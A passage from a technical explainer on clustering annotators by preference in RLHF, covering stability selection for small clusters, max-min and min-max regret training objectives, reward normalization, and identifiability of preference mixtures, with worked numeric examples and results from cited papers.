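Prediction strength avoids this by taking the score of the worst cluster, but it can still miss a minority that has been merged into a larger cluster. Suppose the test half correctly separates 5 minority members from 95 others, while the clusters from the training half group together everyone with at least four first-answer choices. Nearly all pairs of minority members stay together, so the minority cluster scores 0.98, even though the training clusters merge it with part of the majority. The majority cluster scores 0.54 because the training clusters split it. The overall score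 is therefore 0.54, which is low enough to reveal a problem but wrongly identifies the majority cluster as the unstable one. If the training half had put everyone in one cluster and left the other empty, the prediction strength would be 1.

### Why ten people are at a disadvantage

A resample may contain too few members of a small group to fit a reward function for them. The table shows how likely this is for the 10 minority annotators. It counts each person once, because someone who appears twice in a bootstrap sample adds weight but no new answers.

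| | Bootstrap sample of 200 | Half-sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of different members | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Fewer than 3 members | 0.6% | 5% |
| Fewer than 4 members | 3% | 17% |
| Fewer than 5 members | 11% | 37% |

If a usable reward function needs data from five people, more than a third of half-samples will contain too few members of the minority cluster to recover it, no matter how distinctive its preferences are. A group of two would have no members in 13% of bootstrap samples and 25% of half-samples.

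Each misplaced person also lowers a small cluster's Jaccard score more than a large one's. In the invented population, the model with the correct parameters assigns everyone who chose the first answer at least seven times to the minority cluster, which gives it about 8.5 people. A refit that raises the cutoff to eight leaves about 4.1 of them, and one that lowers it to six expands the cluster to about 17.5. In both cases the minority cluster's Jaccard score is 0.49, low enough for it to count as dissolved, while the majority's score stays above 0.95.

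The cutoff moves mainly because the estimated mixing weight varies between samples. Under a large-sample approximation, which is rough for such a small group, the cutoff would move in about two of every five resamples, even if each refit found the best solution. The average Jaccard score would then be about 0.8, so the minority cluster would narrowly pass the threshold of 0.75. This score measures how well the fits agree with each other, not how well they match the real group. The cluster of 8.5 people contains only 6.5 of the 10 minority members, and its Jaccard similarity to the actual minority is 0.54.

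Stratified resampling reduces the disadvantage of small clusters by drawing a fixed number of annotators from each cluster, here 10 from the minority and 190 from the majority. If the developer knew the true groups, the chance of getting fewer than five different minority members in a bootstrap sample would fall from 11% to 2%. But the developer usually has only the fitted clusters, and stratifying on those is circular, because any cluster the first fit found is guaranteed a place in every resample. It also removes much of the variation in the cluster's share, the main reason the cutoff moves. A high stability score under stratified resampling shows only that the model can find the cluster again when its members are sure to be present.

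The circularity disappears if the strata come from information recorded before the clustering, such as an annotator's language. Otherwise, the developer can keep ordinary resampling and check whether the low scores occur mainly in samples with few members of the cluster. If they do, the cluster may be real but too small to recover reliably from the available data. If the score is low even when most members are present, the cluster is doubtful.

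### A stable clustering can have the wrong number of clusters

The case for stability selection assumes that a wrong number of clusters makes the result vary across resamples. With too many clusters, the algorithm has to split a group, and it may split a different one each time. With too few, it has to merge groups, and it may merge different ones each time.

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) proves that in large samples, stability often fails to show whether the number of clusters is correct. It considers algorithms, such as K-means, that minimize an objective and whose solutions approach the best possible value as the sample grows. If only one clustering achieves that value, every large sample leads to nearly the same clustering, so the algorithm is stable. If several clusterings are equally good because the data are symmetric, different samples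 lead to different ones, and the algorithm is unstable. Neither result depends on whether the number of clusters is correct. *Stability of k-Means Clustering* (Ben-David, Pál and Simon, 2007) later completed the theory for K-means by showing how its stability depends on the number of optimal solutions.

One of the 2006 examples is a population spread evenly between 0 and 1. If these values measured how much people like short answers, there would be no groups. Yet for any $k$, the only best solution cuts the range into $k$ equal intervals, so k-means would be stable with two, five or nine clusters. In another example, k-means is run with three clusters on two separate, equally large blocks of people. It is unstable because it can split either block equally well. If one block is made slightly larger, splitting that block becomes the only best solution, and k-means becomes stable with three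 clusters.

The same thing happens in the invented population, even with only 200 annotators. If K-means always found its best solution, with about 76 people in the upper cluster, it would return the same cutoff in well over 90% of bootstrap samples. Both clusters would score close to 1, compared with about 0.8 for the cluster that reflects the minority. A developer who chose the more stable result would keep a split through the middle of the majority.

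### Replies to the objection

Von Luxburg, a coauthor of the 2006 paper, later argued that its most discouraging result depends on an idealized algorithm that always finds the best solution. In practice, K-means gets stuck in different local optima, and this can be informative. She describes a proof by Bubeck and colleagues for two well-separated normal distributions. With a suitable random start, K-means is stable when run with two clusters. When run with three, it splits one distribution about half the time and the other the rest of the time.

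Shamir and Tishby gave another reply, which von Luxburg also summarizes. Even if instability shrinks to zero for every number of clusters, it can shrink faster for some than for others, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{n}$ reveals the difference. This scaled instability tends to be larger when a boundary between clusters runs through a crowded region, where a small shift changes many people's assignments. Splitting a real group creates such a boundary, so too many clusters should still look less stable than the correct number. But the theorem assumes continuous data. In the invented population, the boundary lies between three and four first-answer choices. Nobody can have a count between those two, so the boundary can shift a little without reassigning anyone.

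Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) add that a stable clustering can still have its boundary in a crowded region. They also show that, without strong assumptions about the population, the stability measured in a finite sample is not guaranteed to be close to its true value. Von Luxburg considers the counterexamples artificial and expects the rule to hold for most real data.

These replies help least with small groups. They mainly show that stability can detect when there are too many clusters, but a small group is often lost because there are too few. With too few clusters, von Luxburg says, the result can be stable or unstable depending on subtle features of the data. In her example, the data has three equally large groups, and K-means with two clusters nearly always merges the same two. The initialization used in the proof also discards any preliminary cluster center that attracts too few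 points. In the simplified version for groups of similar size, the cutoff is roughly $1/(K \ln K)$ of the data, or about 4% for ten clusters. This protects against outliers but could also discard the center for a group that makes up 1% of the data.

*Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions* (Lange et al., 2004) offers a more modest justification, interpreting stability as how well one sample's clusters predict the cluster labels in a second sample. It reports good results on simulated and gene-expression data. Failing to predict a second sample is a good reason to distrust a large cluster, but a method that passes may still be reproducing a wrong answer.

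### How a weight floor makes a spurious cluster stable

According to R Documentation, very inflexible clustering methods can produce clusters that are stable but not valid. A weight floor makes a mixture model less flexible in this way. With a floor of 0.20 in the invented population, hard assignment at the end of the fit gives the small cluster everyone who chose the first answer at least six times, about 8.5 minority members and 9 majority annotators.

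Without a floor, the cutoff moves between resamples mainly because the mixing weight changes. The floor holds the weight at 0.20 in nearly every resample, so the cutoff rarely moves. The same large-sample approximation gives this mixed cluster an average Jaccard score of about 0.96, compared with 0.8 for the more accurate cluster that the model finds without a floor.

A minimum size constraint can make a cluster look stable even when there are no groups. Suppose all 200 annotators choose the first answer with probability 0.3, and the developer requires at least 30 people in the small cluster. The cluster will consist of the roughly 30 people who happened to choose the first answer five or more times. In a bootstrap sample, the number of such people typically changes by about 5, so a few others join the cluster or a few drop out. If every refit starts with the small cluster leaning toward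 the first answer, its average Jaccard score is about 0.88, which counts as highly stable.

The developer should therefore calculate stability without the floor or size constraint. If the method requires the constraint, it is fairer to compare its stability score with the score the same constrained method gets on a simulated population without clusters.

Collecting new answers from the same annotators is another check, because a chance pattern in ten answers is unlikely to continue in the next ten. Höppner and Böttcher (2007), in *Matching Partitions over Time to Reliably Capture Local Clusters in Noisy Domains*, apply this idea to business data. They note that a small real cluster is hard to distinguish from a chance accumulation of points, and they match clusters across time periods to distinguish the two more reliably. Resampling can't replace this check, because every resample reuses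 the same answers, including any chance patterns in them.

### Annotator and preference data

There is little evidence on how well stability selection works for annotator clusters, and common methods choose clusters by other criteria. Chidambaram and colleagues relied on validation data and left the stability of EM with language models to future research. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups annotators by how often they agree on tasks such as detecting hate speech. It sets the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators who labeled any one text, preferably an odd number to avoid ties. This keeps the later aggregation simple but doesn't test whether the clusters would reappear under resampling.

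Many annotation projects are also too small for resampling people. In one of Belay and colleagues' datasets, 11 annotators labeled the sentiment of texts in Nigerian Pidgin, and the method sorted them into clusters of three, three and five. A random sample of five annotators would include at most one member of a given three-person cluster 58% of the time. Resampling the texts would be more practical, and would show whether the measured agreement between annotators is reliable, but not whether other annotators would form the same clusters.

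With large language models, the main obstacle is computing time. Chidambaram and colleagues report that one DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Even if a single run updates all the clusters, 100 resamples with five rounds of EM each would take about 125 hours on the same hardware, not counting repeated starts. A developer could make the test practical by freezing most of the network and refitting only the last layer for each resample. But the frozen layers would still contain what the network learned from all the annotators, including those left out of the resample, so the clusters would look somewhat more stable than they are.

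## What does a max-min training objective protect?

A mixture model produces several reward functions, but developers usually serve everyone the same language model, so they have to combine the functions to train it. If they average the functions using the mixing weights, the preferences of a 95% majority can still override those of a 5% minority. A max-min objective instead trains the model to raise the reward of whichever cluster currently has the lowest.

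### Training for the worst-served cluster

MaxMin-RLHF takes its objective from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Chakraborty and colleagues adopt the egalitarian rule, under which society should do as much as it can for whoever is worst off. With clusters in place of individuals, this becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{k} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

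Once the clusters have their reward functions, training repeats three steps:

1. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, and every cluster's reward function scores the answers.
2. The algorithm finds the cluster with the lowest average score.
3. It updates the policy to raise that cluster's reward, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

This procedure doesn't use the mixing weights. Suppose that in the invented population each cluster's rewards for the two answers average zero. The minority's rewards are then 0.42 for the first answer and −0.42 for the second, and the majority's are the reverse. If the policy gives the first answer more than half the time, the majority is worse off and the next update favors the second answer. The opposite happens if it gives the first answer less than half the time. Training settles near an even split,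 so the 10 people in the minority have as much influence as the 190 in the majority. With a weak penalty, a policy trained on the average reward would almost always give the second answer.

### The impossibility theorem for a single reward function

To motivate their method, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF must fail some groups. They define a group's alignment gap as what it loses when the developer trains on the pooled reward function instead of the group's own. Their theorem states that for a group $u$ with a share $\eta_u$ of the feedback,

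$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L\, D^2}\;\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u).$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive group $u$ is. It equals the distance between the preferences of $u$ and those of some other group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any remaining group. The invented population has only two groups, so $\epsilon$ is the difference between their probabilities, 0.4. The product $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is then 0.38 for the minority, which equals the distance between its true probability of 0.7 and the pooled prediction of 0.32. For the majority, the product is 0.02.

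This bound depends more on how distinctive a group is than on its size. When a group shrinks from 5% to 1% of the feedback, $1-\eta_u$ only rises from 0.95 to 0.99. The gap also depends on the penalty $\beta$, because a strong penalty keeps every policy close to the reference model, which limits how much a group can lose.

The other constants make the bound too loose to estimate the gap. $D$ limits the size of the reward function's features, and $\lambda$ is zero if some of those features are redundant. $L$ is one divided by the smallest probability that the policy gives to any answer. A language model gives some answers probabilities very close to zero, so $L$ is enormous and the bound is tiny.

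The proof also contains a minor error. It bounds the gap by the squared distance between two sets of reward parameters, yet its last line squares $D$ but not $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$. Squaring both changes the minority's factor from 0.38 to 0.14. The bound is still positive, so the qualitative conclusion holds.

Two minorities with similar preferences can bring the bound close to zero. Suppose 5% of annotators choose the first answer with probability 0.7, another 5% with probability 0.68, and everyone else with probability 0.3. The pooled prediction is wrong by 0.36 for the most distinctive group, but $\epsilon$ is only 0.02 because the other small group is nearly as far from the majority. In the proof, "the minority" means the most distant group, whatever its size.

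None of this shows that max-min training closes the gap. If two groups have different optimal policies, no single policy is optimal for both, and the objective determines which group is served less well.

### What the 2024 experiments tested

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write movie reviews for two simulated groups. One group, 80% of the population, preferred positive reviews, and the other 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. The conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both positive and short, and neither group cared about the other's criterion. The researchers defined the groups themselves and don't describe a clustering step for this test.

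They then used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with opposite tastes. One wanted answers an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices as the proportions of the two groups changed.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average of the two |
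|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the minority's drop in accuracy had already occurred when the other group outnumbered it two to one. An ordinary test set, with the same 10:1 ratio as the training data, would not have revealed the drop, because overall accuracy would have been 0.69, the same as with equal groups.

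To test the full method, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B for three pairs of opposed groups. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's answers. Each cell below gives the win rates in percent for the two groups in a pair.

| Pair of groups | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
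| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The comparison with the last column is misleading because max-min training had evenly split users, and only the single-reward baselines had uneven ratios. Max-min training led the baseline with the same even split by 1 to 8 points, and with 50 prompts a difference of a few points could be chance. Both sides of each pair also preferred the trained model to the original, even when one side wanted friendly answers and the other unfriendly ones, so part of the gain may come from better answers in general. The experiments did not test whether the method can find a small cluster and protect it.

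### Rewards have no natural zero

The Bradley-Terry model leaves an additive constant undetermined in each cluster's reward function. This doesn't affect ordinary RLHF, because the constant shifts every policy's reward equally. But max-min training compares rewards between clusters to find the lowest, so the constants can change which cluster counts as worst off.

Suppose a developer can choose among four policies, which give clusters A and B the following average rewards.

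| Policy | Reward of A | Reward of B | Lower of the two | B's reward plus 3 | Lower of the two after the change | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | **2** |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | **6** | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | **3.5** | 6.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 10 |

Max-min picks policy 3, where the lower reward is 3.5. If the developer adds 3 to all of B's rewards, max-min picks policy 2. Adding 8 instead makes it pick policy 1, and subtracting 4 makes it pick policy 4. All these versions of B's reward function fit the annotators' answers equally well, yet each leads to a different language model. In practice, the constant added to B's rewards depends on accidents such as the starting values of the network's last layer.

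*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which one cluster's reward function scores every answer lower than the others do and so largely determines the policy by itself.

### Min-max regret

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how far each cluster falls short of its own best policy. The regret of cluster $k$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big],$$

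where $\pi_k^*$ is the policy trained for that cluster alone. Their objective minimizes the largest regret, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. A constant added to $r_k$ appears in both terms and cancels.

In the four-policy example, the best available reward is 10 for A and 4 for B. Policy 3 has a regret of 6 for A and 0.5 for B, while policy 1 has a regret of 0 for A and 2 for B. Min-max regret picks policy 1, even though B likes it least, because its largest regret of 2 is the smallest among the four policies.

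Min-max regret works better than max-min when no policy can please a cluster. If careless annotators formed a cluster that received a reward of 1 from every policy, the lowest reward would be 1 under policies 1, 2 and 3. Max-min would then rank these three equally, so B would lose its protection. The careless cluster's regret would be zero under every policy, so it would not affect min-max regret.

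A direct implementation takes a lot of compute because the policy has to generate new answers throughout training and every cluster's policy has to score them. Chidambaram and colleagues tested a version that saves compute by reusing the recorded comparisons. Each cluster $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and annotator $i$'s answers count in proportion to $\sum_k w_k \gamma_{ik}$, where $\gamma_{ik}$ is cluster $k$'s responsibility for annotator $i$ from EM. After a few batches of training, the algorithm measures each cluster's regret and raises the weights of clusters where it is high.

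| Method | Worst regret, GlobalOpinionQA | Worst regret, MPI |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret, cheaper version | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One policy trained by ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mix of the cluster policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The experiment used GlobalOpinionQA survey answers to simulate users from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). The method cut the worst regret almost in half compared with ordinary DPO. But the worst-served country was Mexico, which had twice Britain's share of users. Britain, the smallest group, had a regret of only 0.78 under ordinary DPO and none under the new method. This dataset therefore mainly tested whether the method helps badly served groups, which aren't necessarily small.

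Chidambaram and colleagues used statements from MPI, such as "act wild and crazy", to simulate people with three different personalities. The improvement over ordinary DPO was smaller on MPI, and the regret of another cluster rose from 1.46 to 1.74. They measured regret for the four clusters they had fitted, not for the three personalities. The method's derivation assumes that EM has already found the correct groups, and these figures don't show whether it had.

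Group size also matters again in the lightweight version, because a cluster's total influence on training is its weight multiplied by its expected number of members. With equal weights, the method is ordinary DPO. In the invented population, the minority would need a weight 19 times the majority's to have equal influence. Chidambaram and colleagues ran 20 rounds with a learning rate of 0.01. Even if the weights accumulate from round to round, reaching that ratio would require a difference in regret of about 15 throughout training, and the largest regret they report is 6.26.

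### What normalization assumes

Subtracting each cluster's best reward is one of several ways to remove the arbitrary constant. Wang and colleagues list others that researchers have used, including subtracting the lowest reward, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For the four policies above, the methods disagree:

| Adjustment to each cluster's rewards | Policy that max-min picks |
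|---|---|
| Subtract the lowest reward | 3 |
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | 2 |
| Subtract the highest reward | 1 |
| Subtract the reward from the reference model | Whichever policy is the reference |

The constants the reward functions started with don't affect the result of any of the four adjustments. But each adjustment makes a different assumption about when two clusters are equally well off, and no set of comparisons can show which is right. The last adjustment always keeps the existing policy here, because A and B rank the four policies in opposite orders, so any change makes one cluster worse off.

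Wang and colleagues choose an adjustment that takes the penalty into account. For each prompt, they replace the reward by

$$r_k(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[ e^{r_k(x,y')/\beta} \right].$$

The term they subtract is the highest value of reward minus penalty that any policy could achieve for cluster $k$ on that prompt. Let $J_k(\pi)$ be the cluster's average reward minus the penalty, and $J_k^*$ its highest possible value. The max-min objective then becomes

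$$\max_\pi \min_k \big( J_k(\pi) - J_k^* \big) = -\min_\pi \max_k \big( J_k^* - J_k(\pi) \big),$$

so max-min with this normalization is the same as min-max regret, if regret includes the penalty.

The solution has a convenient form. If a developer has already trained a policy $\pi_k$ for each cluster, the best combined policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k},$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ add up to one. A short optimization finds the weights, and no further reinforcement learning is necessary. In the invented population, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the two cluster policies give the first answer 70% and 30% of the time. The weights come out equal, and the combined policy gives each answer half the time.

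Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5-7B with three preference sets of equal size, one each for helpful, harmless and humorous answers. They measured how often each model beat the reference model on each criterion, where 50% is parity. With a strong penalty, the lowest of the three win rates was 53.1% for their method and 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With a weak penalty, it was 46.3% against 44.6%, so both methods did worse than the reference model on their weakest criterion. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the normalization, because the MaxMin-RLHF baseline used ready-made reward models from other sources. The experiment also used known preference sets instead of inferred clusters.

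Removing the constant does not put the clusters' rewards on the same scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a reward difference reflects how consistently people choose one answer, which may not match how much the choice matters to them. A cluster that picks its favorite 90% of the time has a reward difference of 2.2, and one that picks it 60% of the time has a difference of 0.4. Min-max regret therefore favors consistent clusters over hesitant or careless ones. Dividing each cluster's rewards by their standard deviation removes this advantage, but it also makes the rewards of a cluster that hardly cares count as much as any other cluster's.

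### Lost clusters and spurious clusters

Both objectives see the annotators only through the fitted reward functions. The effect is easy to calculate in the invented population. Suppose the small cluster's reward function prefers the first answer by $a$, the large cluster's prefers the second by $b$, and the penalty is negligible. If the policy gives the first answer a share $p$ of the time, the regrets are $a(1-p)$ and $bp$. They are equal at

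$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The table applies this to several of the fits from earlier examples. For max-min, it again assumes that each cluster's two rewards average zero.

| Fit | Small cluster's probability of the first answer | Large cluster's probability | First answer under max-min | First answer under min-max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct clusters | 0.70 | 0.30 | 50% | 50% |
| Hard assignment, stuck at four people | 0.84 | 0.31 | 50% | 67% |
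| Hard assignment without mixing weights, 38 people | 0.58 | 0.26 | 50% | 24% |
| Soft EM with a weight floor of 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 50% | under 5% |
| Soft EM from a bad start, five rounds | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0% | 0% |
| No minority exists, minimum cluster size of 30 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 50% | 13% |

In the fit that stopped after five rounds, both clusters prefer the second answer, so the policy never gives the first one. The max-min objective is designed to protect groups like the 10 minority annotators, but it doesn't help them here because it can't recover a cluster that the fitting has lost.

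Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a language model when they removed one of the three policies before combining the others. They measured rewards relative to the reference model, which scores zero. Without the humorous policy, the reward for humor fell from 0.19 to −0.10. The rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness also fell below zero when their policies were missing.

The last row of the table shows the opposite error, a spurious cluster created by a size constraint. Everyone prefers the second answer, but max-min gives them the first answer half the time. Ordinary averaging would limit the damage because the spurious cluster would count for only 15% of the total. Max-min and min-max regret treat it the same as a real group because neither objective takes size into account.

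A spurious cluster can also take protection away from a real minority. Suppose the fit in the four-policy example returns a third cluster, C, that matches no group and has rewards of 5, 1, 1 and 1 under policies 1 to 4. Max-min now selects policy 1, which has the highest minimum reward, 2, instead of policy 3. B's reward falls from 3.5 to 2.

### Egalitarian and utilitarian objectives

A utilitarian objective maximizes the average reward, weighting each cluster by its share of the population. Suppose A has 190 members and B has 10. Moving from policy 1 to policy 3 reduces the reward of each member of A by 6 units and increases that of each member of B by 1.5, so A loses 1,140 units in total and B gains 15. A utilitarian would reject the change, but an egalitarian would accept it because B starts with less.

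The egalitarian case for max-min is strongest when the minority has no other model to use, or when small conveniences for many people would otherwise outweigh a serious harm to a few. Max-min also has a practical advantage over giving every cluster equal weight. Splitting the majority into two identical clusters would increase its total weight under equal weighting, but it leaves the lowest reward unchanged.

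However, the egalitarian rule applies to individuals, while the training objective uses cluster averages, so the worst-off person may belong to a cluster with a high average reward. When hard assignment leaves six minority annotators in the majority cluster, their low rewards have little effect on an average over 196 people.

The utilitarian average doesn't need a common zero for the groups' rewards, but it still depends on their scale. It also differs from ordinary RLHF, which averages choice probabilities instead of rewards. Suppose 30% of people prefer the first answer by 4 units and 70% prefer the second by 1 unit. The average reward favors the first answer by 0.5. But the minority chooses the first answer 98% of the time and the majority chooses it 27% of the time, so a pooled model predicts 48% and favors the second answer. A mixture model with correct clusters could recover the average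 reward and help this minority without a max-min objective.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two proposals that lie between these positions. Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximize the population's welfare while guaranteeing protected groups a minimum level. In the four-policy example, a minimum of 3 for B would lead to policy 2. But an absolute minimum again requires a meaningful zero. Kihyun Kim and colleagues (2026) aim to represent groups with different favorite answers in proportion to their size. In the invented population, this would give the first answer 5% of the time, compared with almost never under the utilitarian objective and half the time under max-min.

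### Different answers for known groups

All these objectives produce one compromise policy for everyone. Brodkey and colleagues instead let the policy depend on group membership, which a service might know from a user's settings or stored history. They also criticize the guarantee from Ramesh and colleagues' approach, which minimizes the largest group loss. This limits the worst loss, but another group's loss can still be far above the lowest possible for that group.

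Distortion measures how well the learned policy serves each group. It is the group's average utility from its best fixed lottery divided by its average utility from the learned policy, where a fixed lottery is a fixed set of probabilities for the candidate answers to a prompt. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would with its best fixed lottery. The algorithm keeps one lottery per group and gives each user a weighted average of the lotteries for all the groups that user belongs to. Each new comparison updates the lotteries of those groups, so the algorithm can handle overlapping groups.

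With utilities between 0 and 1 and enough data, the guarantee for every group approaches

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{b}+1}{e^{b}-1},$$

where $b$ measures how reliably people choose the answer with higher utility. The bound is 1.08 for $b = 1$ and 2.07 for $b = 4$. It gets worse as choices become more reliable, because a person who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer and the penalty allows the policy to give it, the distortion approaches 1. The invented minority is such a group, so its members would simply receive the first answer and the majority the second.

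Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people who had rated four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. One of the six overlapping groups was the whole population, and the others were defined by age, coffee expertise and other traits. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.12 for serving all four coffees equally often and 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which learns one lottery for the whole population. Learning from the whole population raised average utility but left several groups worse off than no learning.

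Group size still affects how much data is needed, because the error in the guarantee shrinks as more of the group's members are sampled. With two groups and two candidate answers, the formula requires about 50,000 members of a group to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than 10 percentage points among them. For a 5% group, that means sampling about a million people. The coffee results, from about 3,000 people per training run, suggest that far fewer are often enough.

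The method requires each person's group label during training and again when the person uses the model, and the developer has to list the groups in advance. It offers no guarantee for a group that a mixture model has to infer from anonymous answers.

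## How can these methods create clusters that the data do not support?

A spurious cluster can arise even when every annotator is careful and every calculation is correct. It can come from chance, from a model that assumes separate groups where people differ only by degree, or from a set of questions that many different populations would answer the same way. Weight floors and size constraints make all of these errors more likely because they keep clusters that would otherwise shrink or disappear.

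### Chance patterns in ten answers

Suppose that the invented population has no minority, so all 200 annotators choose the first answer with probability 0.3. About 9.5 of them will still choose it at least six times out of ten by chance, enough to fill a cluster with a weight of 0.05. Those people choose the first answer 63% of the time in the recorded data, close to the real minority's 70%, but in new comparisons they would choose it about 30% of the time.

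More answers per person reduce the problem quickly. With 30 comparisons each, the same 60% cutoff is 18 first-answer choices. On average, only 0.13 of the 200 people would reach it by chance, while about nine in ten real minority members would reach it. If a size constraint still required ten members, the algorithm would take the ten people who chose the first answer most often, but they would have chosen it at a rate of only 0.48, compared with 0.62 after ten comparisons. Adding annotators doesn't lower the share who reach the cutoff by chance. Among 2,000 people with ten comparisons each, about 95 would choose the first answer at least six times, which is still 5%.

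Even without a floor, a two-cluster model often fits a difference between clusters that does not exist in the population. In about half of all samples from this uniform population, the annotators' counts vary by chance a little more than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The two-cluster model then fits best when its clusters have different preferences.

### What one answer per person can't reveal

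Chance errors shrink as data accumulate, but some ambiguities remain no matter how many annotators answer. A mixture is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its groups and their preferences uniquely. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that a single binary comparison per person is not enough. Suppose half the population prefers one answer by a reward difference of $z$, and the other half prefers the opposite answer by the same amount. The share choosing the first answer is then

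$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(z) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-z) = \tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(-z) = 1-\sigma(z)$. This holds for every pair of answers and every $z$, including zero. Two camps with strong, opposite views therefore produce the same data as a population in which nobody cares.

The proof covers one comparison per person. The paper also claims that no finite number would be enough, but in this example a second comparison helps. If the two camps choose their favorite 70% of the time, people who answer the same question twice will agree with themselves 58% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent people.

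Two answers per person are still too few to identify the clusters. They determine only the average probability of choosing the first answer and how much that probability varies between people, but there are three unknowns: one cluster's weight and the two clusters' probabilities. For example, the invented population would give the same distribution of answers as one in which 20% of people choose the first answer with probability 0.49 and 80% with probability 0.28, so that nobody prefers it.

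A third answer from each annotator separates the two populations in principle, but detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 14,000 annotators. With ten answers from each of the 200 annotators, the data are typically only about eight times as probable under the true groups as under the alternative. The data therefore barely determine a cluster's weight, so a weight floor can set it instead and do a lot of damage while lowering the likelihood very little. With a floor of 0.20, soft EM ended at probabilities of 0.51 and 0.28, almost exactly those of the alternative population.

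### Choices among three answers

The cancellation disappears when people choose among three answers. Suppose half the population gives three answers rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half gives them −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison is still an even split. But if people pick their favorite of the three, the first and third answers get 44% each and the second only 12%. An indifferent population would choose each answer a third of the time.

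Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences, even a continuous one, given unlimited people. The theorem has several conditions:

- Each person's reward must be a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as relevance and style. The weights differ between people.
- The features must vary freely around zero, so that the dataset separates the effect of one feature from that of another.
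- The questions people receive must be unrelated to their preferences.
- Extreme weights must be rare enough that the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments determine it completely.

The first condition is the hardest to meet in practice, because a neural reward model learns its features from the same comparisons. Many binary answers from one person can also reveal that person's weights, but only if they cover at least as many different comparisons as there are weights. The proof also assumes that the person's exact choice probabilities are known.

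They tested the theory on their three simulated personalities. Each personality assigned weights to five traits, such as extraversion, and scored short phrases by those weights. The first two personalities were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of users. The third was unrelated to them and made up the other 40%. Every user answered one question by choosing from two or three phrases. The table shows accuracy in percent for each personality.

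| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies trained on the true labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| K-means clusters, choices among three | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| K-means clusters, choices between two | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| One policy for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

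With ordinary pairs, EM-DPO was barely better than chance for the first personality. Among the methods that didn't know the labels, the single policy did best for the third personality, presumably because the other two nearly cancel each other out. Using choices among three instead of pairs raised EM-DPO's accuracy for the opposed personalities by 6.9 and 3.4 points. Part of that gain may come from the extra information in each answer, since K-means also improved by about 1.5 points. Accuracy was still almost 20 points below what was possible with the true labels, so a mixture may be hard to recover even when it is identifiable.

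They probably also report regret for four clusters on this dataset because they chose four clusters during tuning. At least one of the four must then have duplicated, split or blended personalities.

### How long a ranking has to be

Li and colleagues give a different condition for rankings. A mixture of $k$ clusters over rankings of $m$ answers is not identifiable when

$$m \le 2k-1.$$

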